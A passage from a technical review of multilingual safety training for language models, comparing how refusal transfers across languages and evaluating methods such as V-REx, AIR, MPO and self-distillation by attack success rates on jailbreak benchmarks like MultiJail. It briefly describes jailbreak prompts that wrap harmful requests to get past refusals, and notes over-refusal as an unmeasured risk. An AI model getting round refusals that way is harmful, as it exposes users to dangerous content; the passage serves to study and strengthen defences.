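If refusal transfers mainly between related languages, a developer should train in one language from each family. If it depends mainly on how well the model knows each language from pretraining, English may be the best training language even for protecting a distant language such as Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues provide the best evidence. They trained twelve copies of the 8B model, each on 2,889 examples in a single language. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for eight of them. The last column is the average over the eleven languages not used in training.

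| Training language | Tested in the same language | Tested in English | Tested in Latvian | Average of the other eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 8.9 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 11.6 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 26.6 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
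| Latvian | 8.1 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 22.0 |

Transfer between languages is far from symmetrical. The model trained in English gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, while the model trained in Latvian did so for 35.0% of English requests. Training in English worked better than training in the test language for seven of the other eleven languages, including Latvian.

Training in a related language helps, but training in English can help more. Training in Lithuanian, the closest relative of Latvian, protected Latvian better than training in Spanish or Polish did, but English and French worked better still. Training in Spanish brought the Portuguese ASR down to 1.9%, while training in English brought it down to 0.4%.

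Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the small model often replied in the wrong language. After training in French, it answered only 7.6% of Slovak requests in Slovak and had an ASR of 1.9%, compared with 78.6% and 25.3% after training in Italian. Training in French may therefore look safer partly because the model switched to a language in which it refuses more reliably.

This problem doesn't affect the English results, because every version of the model answered at least 99.8% of English requests in English. Even so, the ASR in English was lower after training in French, Italian, German, Portuguese or Spanish (1.1% to 6.6%) than after training in any of the six lower-resource languages (10.5% to 35.0%). How closely the languages are related could explain part of this, since English is closer to German and French than to Latvian. But Polish, Slovenian and Latvian are all distant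 relatives of English, and their results range from 12.0% to 35.0%.

Poor training data, another possible explanation, does not seem to account for the Latvian results on its own. A reviewer read machine translations of 100 training pairs from each language and judged the rejected answer dangerous in only 63 of the Latvian pairs. The German count was even lower, at 57, yet refusal transferred well from German.

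Bansal and Mishra found the same kind of asymmetry within one group of languages. They trained their classifier on translations of the same data into Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi and tested each version on 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent. The average F1 was 85.6 for the version trained in Hindi, which has the most text of the three, 84.8 for Kannada, and 78.0 for Sindhi, which has the least. Even on Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than the Sindhi version (86.1 against 85.6). The Kannada version did nearly as well on average as the Hindi one, although Kannada is a Dravidian language and most of the region's northern languages are not.

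They also compared Hindi with Chinese as training languages. On six languages from the Indic cluster, the classifier scored 86.3 after training in Hindi and 82.7 after training in Chinese. On six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster, it scored 85.8 after Chinese and 85.1 after Hindi. Training in the more similar language therefore helped in both clusters, but by 3.6 points in the first and only 0.7 in the second. Training in both languages gave the best results in both clusters (87.6 and 87.4). This is some evidence that diversity helps, though the combined set also had more examples.

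How well protection transfers also depends on which language is left out. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a classifier in ten Indic languages and English, then tested it in six Indic languages left out of training. The average F1 for prompts was 88.0 in the trained languages. In the others it ranged from 83.9 in Nepali to 75.3 in Konkani, a drop of about 4 to 13 points. The paper reports a drop of roughly 4–8%, which understates the worst cases.

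The scores don't follow kinship with the training languages. Konkani and Dogri had the two lowest scores, even though they are closely related to Marathi and Punjabi respectively, which were both in the training set. The more likely explanation is how well the underlying model knows each language, since Nepali, which scored higher, has much more text available than either.

The results for held-out languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment fit the same pattern, though less clearly. Georgian, Armenian and Basque have no close relative among the training languages, yet Apertus's ASR in them after training was between 1.1% and 1.7%. Zulu had the worst result, even though the training set included Swahili, which is related to it. Zulu has far less text online than those three languages. However, Luxembourgish also has little text and ended at 2.1%, perhaps because it is so close to German.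 A close relative may matter most when the model has seen little of the language itself.

Pretraining coverage of both the training language and the language that benefits therefore predicts transfer better than kinship does, though kinship appears to have some effect. Adding training languages seems to help up to a point, but a few may be enough for languages that the model already knows fairly well. Diversity among the training languages could plausibly help, and Zheng cites earlier work in which a small number of very different training domains was enough. None of the experiments here separates the effect of diversity from that of the number of languages or the amount of data.

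The ranking is also hard to interpret because languages with more text usually have better translation, better test data and more safety tuning by the original developer. Any of these could produce part of the pattern.

### Spreading a fixed number of examples

None of these studies varies the number of languages while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In RefusEU, the twelve-language set had twelve times as many examples as the English set, and every run made three passes over its data, so the model trained on twelve languages also received about twelve times as many updates. The twelve-language set's better results in the 70B model could come from more languages or from more training. The single-language runs do keep the total fixed, but they only compare one language with another.

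For the fixed-size comparison proposed in the section on pretraining, researchers could train every version of the model on the same requests, say 12,000, half harmful and half harmless. One version would be trained on all of them in English, another on 3,000 in each of four languages, and a third on 1,000 in each of twelve. Each version's training data should include each request only once, in a randomly assigned language if there are several. If the researchers instead translated the same 1,000 requests into twelve languages, the twelve-language version would have fewer distinct requests than the English one, and a poor result could come from the lack of variety.

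They should also draw the training languages at random from a list that includes low-resource ones, and repeat the draw several times. This would match the assumption of Dwork and colleagues much more closely than any existing study does. Comparing four closely related languages with four unrelated ones, again at 3,000 examples each, would test the effect of language diversity separately from the effect of the number of languages.

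Repeating each training run would probably help more than adding test requests. With 1,400 requests and an ASR of 5%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.6 percentage points, but the unexplained difference in Polish between two of the RefusEU runs was 7.7 points.

On the invariance view, spreading the examples across more languages should help the languages left out. If pretraining coverage matters most, spreading them could even make refusal worse, because examples in languages such as Latvian, from which refusal transferred poorly, would replace English ones.

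## Does making languages agree beat ordinary multilingual tuning?

Ordinary multilingual tuning trains on each example in the refusal data separately, even when two examples are translations of the same request. Consistency training adds a penalty when the model treats two versions of a request differently. IRM's supporters expect this penalty to beat ordinary tuning on the same data, and the sceptics do not.

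The closest test of an invariance penalty in safety training used prompt formats rather than languages as the environments. Wang and colleagues put each harmful request into several formats. Some, such as multiple-choice questions, had answers that a program could check. Others were open-ended jailbreak prompts, which wrap a request in wording meant to get past refusals, and a language model scored the answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average. They then added either V-REx, which penalizes the variance of the losses, or their own method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). The table shows the safety results in percent. The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures.

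| Method | Familiar prompts, correct | Familiar, correct in every format | New prompts, correct | New, correct in every format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 96.92 | 71.15 | 73.04 | 13.73 |
| With V-REx | 82.15 | 35.40 | 62.25 | 8.82 |
| With AIR | 98.46 | 84.62 | 88.24 | 60.78 |

AIR did much better than plain training on new prompts, handling 62 of 102 requests correctly in every format compared with 14. V-REx handled 9, but the five-request difference between it and plain training could be chance.

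The damage on familiar prompts is too large to be chance, but the comparison may not be a fair test of V-REx. Wang and colleagues tried several weights for AIR and report the one they chose, but they report no weight for V-REx and no attempt to tune it. At a weight of zero, V-REx is plain training, so a developer who tuned the weight should not end up far below 71.15%. The result therefore shows only that V-REx can do serious harm at some weight. The 35.40% score is also odd because it would be 36.8 out of 104 requests, while the scores for the methods without V-REx all correspond to whole numbers out of 104. It may be an average over several runs or come from a different test set.

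### Closing a gap from the wrong side

A short derivation shows when V-REx gains by making the better environment worse. Let Rₐ be the loss in the better environment and Rₒ the loss in the worse one. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the objective is

½ (Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4) (Rₐ − Rₒ)².

Its derivative with respect to Rₐ is

½ − (λ/2) (Rₒ − Rₐ),

which is negative once the gap between the losses exceeds 1/λ. From that point, raising Rₐ alone lowers the objective. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% in English and 60% in Swahili, and λ = 4. The objective is 0.60. If English gets worse, to 35%, and Swahili stays the same, the objective falls to 0.54. V-REx ranks the second model higher, although it is worse in English and no better in Swahili.

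Wang and colleagues prove that there is a small change to a neural network's parameters that raises Rₐ, leaves Rₒ almost unchanged and lowers the objective, even though both losses depend on the same parameters. This holds whenever the gap exceeds 1/λ, the better environment's gradient is not zero and the two gradients do not lie along one line. The theorem does not guarantee that training will make this change. The penalty also pushes the worse environment to improve, and if Swahili is easy to improve, the gap may close mostly that way.

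The results fit this account but do not fully confirm it, because the accuracy figures pool all the formats and so do not show whether the checkable formats were the ones that got worse. In mathematics, where a program could check most answers, V-REx lowered the share of problems solved in every format by only 3.89 percentage points, from 64.60% to 60.71%.

AIR replaces the penalty with

λ (Rₒ − r)²,

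where r is the current value of Rₐ, treated as a constant in each update. The penalty now has no gradient through the better environment, so the only way to reduce it is to change the worse one. The reference is fixed only in this sense. Its value still moves as the model changes, and it can still get worse as a side effect of updates to shared parameters.

### Matching representations

Consistency methods for languages differ mainly in what they require to match. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, match the model's internal representations. For each request they take the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt in each of m languages, pass it through a linear map that they train along with the model, and scale the result to length 1. The m vectors form the columns of a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ. These measure how much of the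 vectors lies along each of m perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The consistency loss for one request is

−log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ) ),

where τ is a constant. The total loss adds this, with a weight, to ordinary DPO or SFT on English responses. The method therefore needs translated requests but no translated responses.

With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 when c = 0, 0.04 when c = 0.6 and below 0.001 when c = 1, so most of the pressure to align the two vectors disappears well before they match exactly.

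Bu and colleagues trained on prompts in ten languages and tested on MultiJail, which covers five of those languages and five others. The table shows the average ASR in percent.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B, seen | Qwen-2.5-7B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.27 | 8.06 | 4.38 | 4.13 |
| DPO in English | 10.54 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| DPO in English with consistency loss | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

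On a second test of 180 requests, Qwen gave safe responses to 7.22% of Swahili requests after DPO and 92.78% with the consistency loss. But the DPO baseline was trained only in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the consistency loss beats DPO trained in all ten languages.

Training had mixed effects on other abilities. On a multilingual knowledge test, Qwen's score fell from 55.16% before training to 52.66%, while Gemma's rose from 49.25% to 54.61%. A stricter loss, which pushed up the cosine similarity of every pair of languages, raised Qwen's average share of safe responses from 95.94% to 98.05% but cut its knowledge score to 45.92%. After training with the standard loss, the model often answered in English when the request was in a low-resource language.

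### Matching reward gaps

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, match how strongly a model favours a refusal over a harmful answer. They call this the reward gap:

G(x) = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and the ASR on the same requests was 9% and 57%. The loss for a request x and its translation xₑ is

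( β G(xₑ) − G₀(x) )² + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here G₀ and h₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model, and h is the activation at the end of the English prompt. The first term pulls the gap in the other language towards the English one. The second keeps the model's treatment of English from drifting. This loss is lowest when the gap reaches a specific target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

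The experiment is a fairer comparison with ordinary tuning because the researchers trained every method on the same 700 pairs, made from 100 requests in seven languages. The table shows the average ASR (%) on MultiJail in six of those languages. Zhao and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so their rates are higher than if they counted only harmful answers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
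| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.91 | 10.95 | 37.62 |
| SFT | 22.28 | 10.11 | 35.24 |
| DPO | 14.65 | 10.64 | 36.03 |
| Best of nine ordinary methods | 11.48 | 8.78 | 33.18 |
| MPO | 5.98 | 6.77 | 30.32 |

MPO was the safest method on all three models and had little effect on general ability. Llama's average score on a multi-turn conversation test rose from 5.17 to 5.25 out of 10, while its score on a knowledge test fell from 48.54% to 47.87%.

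Other groups have had less success with it. In Bu and colleagues' tests on unseen languages, Qwen's ASR was 3.62% after either MPO or English DPO, while Gemma's was 2.48% after MPO and 2.79% after English DPO. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* compares the two methods on four models, using several training languages for both. MPO had a lower average ASR than DPO for only one model on MultiJail, but it did better for three on a second test set. Either MPO needs careful tuning or its advantage depends on the training data.

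### Matching answers

The same paper introduces multilingual self-distillation (MSD), which matches the model's answers. It uses two copies of one model. The "teacher" receives a request in, say, Bengali, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" receives only the Bengali request. Training changes the student so that its probabilities for each next token approach the teacher's:

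(1/L) Σ wₜ · KL( p_student ‖ p_teacher ), summed over the L tokens of an answer.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The student generates the answer in the "on-policy" version and the teacher generates it in the "off-policy" version, so nobody has to write any responses.

The weights wₜ concentrate training on the tokens that matter most for refusal. Before scaling, each weight is

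( 1 − Hₜ / log 32 ) · ( 1 − p_student(yₜ*) ),

where yₜ* is the teacher's most probable token and Hₜ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the teacher's distribution over its 32 most probable tokens. If the first factor is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If the first factor is 0.5 and the student's probability is 0.8, it is 0.10. A token on which a confident teacher and the student disagree thus counts about seven times as much.

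The researchers trained in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in these and six unseen languages: Swahili, Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Javanese. The baselines used requests in the same four training languages, with responses written by GPT-4o. The table compares the average ASR (%) of DPO and on-policy MSD on MultiJail. Swahili has its own columns because its rates are much higher than the rest.

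| Model | Seen, DPO | Seen, MSD | Five unseen, DPO | Five unseen, MSD | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, MSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.7 | 2.6 | 17.6 | 2.2 | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 53.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.8 | 2.2 | 12.3 | 4.8 | 94.9 | 67.6 |

MSD had the lower ASR in every comparison, in both seen and unseen languages. For Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, though, the difference in the five unseen languages was little more than one percentage point, and most of MSD's lead in the ten-language average came from Swahili. On Qwen-2.5, KTO, a preference method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, did slightly better than MSD in the five unseen languages, with an ASR of 2.2%.

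MSD also preserved general ability better than some ordinary methods. Llama-3 scored 48.17% on a multilingual knowledge test before training, 48.16% after MSD, 41.53% after DPO and 17.65% after SFT. The large drop after SFT suggests that the SFT baseline was poor, so DPO is the more useful comparison.

### English as the reference language

MPO and MSD both normally use English as the standard for other languages. AIR could do the same if a developer set r to the English loss and penalized each other language's difference from it. Wang and colleagues did not try this, but the experiments with MPO and MSD give some idea of what to expect.

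The reference language has to be safe itself. When Zhao and colleagues set Llama-3.1's targets from its reward gaps in Bengali, its average ASR rose from 31.91% to 58.20%, and its ASR in English rose from 14.60% to 35.56%. Targets from Arabic, its next-safest language on MultiJail, lowered the average to 16.99%, still far above the 5.98% with English. English is not always the best choice, though. Qwen2.5 ended at 30.32% with Chinese as the reference and 35.61% with English, which is worse than several ordinary methods. In the MSD experiments on Qwen-3, English did slightly better than Chinese (10.04% against 11.79%).

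Training must not be able to move the reference towards the weaker languages. Zhao and colleagues tried computing the English reward gap with the model in training instead of the frozen copy. Training could then match the two gaps by shrinking both, and Llama's ASR in English rose to 56.51%. This is the closest result to the V-REx failure with languages as the environments, although the loss lacked V-REx's term for minimising average loss. Gemma and Qwen2.5 did not collapse in this way. MSD showed a similar weakness. When the researchers mixed 5% of the student's parameters into the teacher at each update, Qwen-3's ASR rose from 21.68% before any training to 35.49%.

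Even when the reference language is stable, matching copies its errors into other languages. If a model refuses a harmless question about medicines in English, matching will teach it to refuse the translations too. If it misses an insult that only Filipino speakers would recognize, matching won't teach it to recognize the insult in Filipino. Laws also differ, so the right English answer to a request for the home-brewed beer recipe may be wrong in Arabic.

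AIR would also pull down any language that is safer than English. Neuwinger and colleagues measured an ASR of 13.0% for Llama-3.3-70B in English and 5.3% in translation. If the loss is the ASR, the derivative of AIR's objective with respect to the translated loss is

½ + 2λ (0.053 − 0.130),

which is negative for λ above about 3.2. Training would then gain by giving more harmful answers in translation. Wang and colleagues have a reason for pulling in both directions, because an open-ended answer that scores better than the checkable one may only be exploiting a weak judge. The same argument could apply to a language in which the judge is unreliable, but it hardly justifies making a language less safe when the judge is accurate. A developer could avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to languages that do worse than English.

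### Why matching translations is not IRM

A model can meet the IRM criterion without meeting the consistency criterion, and vice versa. IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every language, so it needs a label for each request but doesn't need translations to be matched. Consistency training compares the model's behaviour on each request with its behaviour on the translation, so it needs matched pairs.

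A representation that records only the topic of a request matches perfectly across every translated pair, because translation leaves the topic unchanged. But if 30% of the English requests about explosives in the training data are harmful and 60% of the Hindi ones are, the best classifier on that feature differs between the languages, so the representation fails the IRM test. Conversely, a rule under which the model answers a Polish request but refuses its Russian translation can pass the IRM test, but consistency training would penalize it.

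MPO is stricter than safety requires in another way. It aims at something close to what Ahnouch and Elaachak call margin invariance, so it penalizes a weaker preference for refusal in Swahili even when the model would refuse anyway. This strictness may still make occasional compliance with harmful requests less likely.

Like IRM and V-REx, the three matching methods can leave in place a cue that survives translation, such as the bluntness of a command.

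A matching method's success is therefore weak evidence for IRM. Bu and colleagues' results are closer to what the pretraining view predicts, because refusal learned in English carried over to other languages once the model represented translations of the same request similarly. However, that similarity came from additional training on translated requests, not from pretraining.

### Other explanations for the gains

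MPO's gains may not depend on agreement with English. Zhao and colleagues replaced the English reward gap for each request with a constant of 1.58, the English average. Llama's ASR was then 5.13%, compared with 5.98% for the full method, and its conversation score was 5.17 instead of 5.25. They describe the benefit of the constant as limited, but on these figures it made the model slightly safer than the full method did. A sensible target for the reward gap seems to be enough, and the English response to each request adds little to safety. The level of the target matters a good deal, since a constant of 2.0 cut the ASR to 2.12% but also lowered the conversation score to 4.47.

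For MSD, the answer depends on the model. When the teacher received the instruction to reason in English but not the English version of the request, Qwen-3's ASR still fell from 21.68% to 11.59%, compared with 10.04% for the full method, so most of the improvement did not require a paired translation. The pair mattered much more in Llama-3, where removing the English request raised the ASR from 2.03% to 8.00%. MSD also trains on the model's own answers, while the DPO baseline used GPT-4o's, which could account for part of the difference between the two methods.

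Some of the improvement may be in fluency rather than refusal. MSD's evaluators, like MPO's, count invalid answers as successful attacks. After off-policy MSD, Qwen-3's ASR in Swahili was 63.81%, of which 57.14 points were invalid answers and 6.67 were unsafe answers. Teaching the model to write coherent Swahili would therefore lower its ASR even if it became no more likely to refuse. Bu and colleagues appear to count differently, since they report an ASR of 30.79% in Swahili for the untrained Qwen-2.5 on MultiJail, where the other two studies report 98% to 99%. ASRs from the three studies are therefore not comparable.

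Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. Bu and colleagues did not measure it, and the main comparisons for MPO and MSD leave it out too. MPO's training pairs are all refusals of harmful requests, and Bu and colleagues' pairs always set a safe response against an unsafe one. The consistency loss doesn't keep different requests apart either, since a model that represented every request identically would minimise it. When Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text, the average share of safe responses was 96.56%, against 95.94% with clean translations. They conclude that safety training tolerates noisy translations, but a model that had learned to refuse almost anything in those languages would produce the same result.

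The ordinary baselines were also fairly weak, with 100 requests per language in one study and four training languages in another. The studies used different tests, but Neuwinger and colleagues' ordinary tuning in 44 languages achieved ASRs of only 2.1% to 3.3% in held-out languages. A consistency penalty would have little room to lower those rates further, though it might still reduce over-refusal or the number of languages needed.

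None of these studies compares IRM, V-REx, group DRO and ordinary training on refusal with languages as the environments. Indirect evidence suggests that, in models of up to 9 billion parameters, matching other languages to a safe and stable reference often lowers the ASR more than ordinary tuning on the same languages. There is a real risk that a symmetric penalty such as V-REx will make the safest language worse, so a developer who tries it should include a penalty weight of zero in the search. These experiments provide no results for IRM or group DRO.
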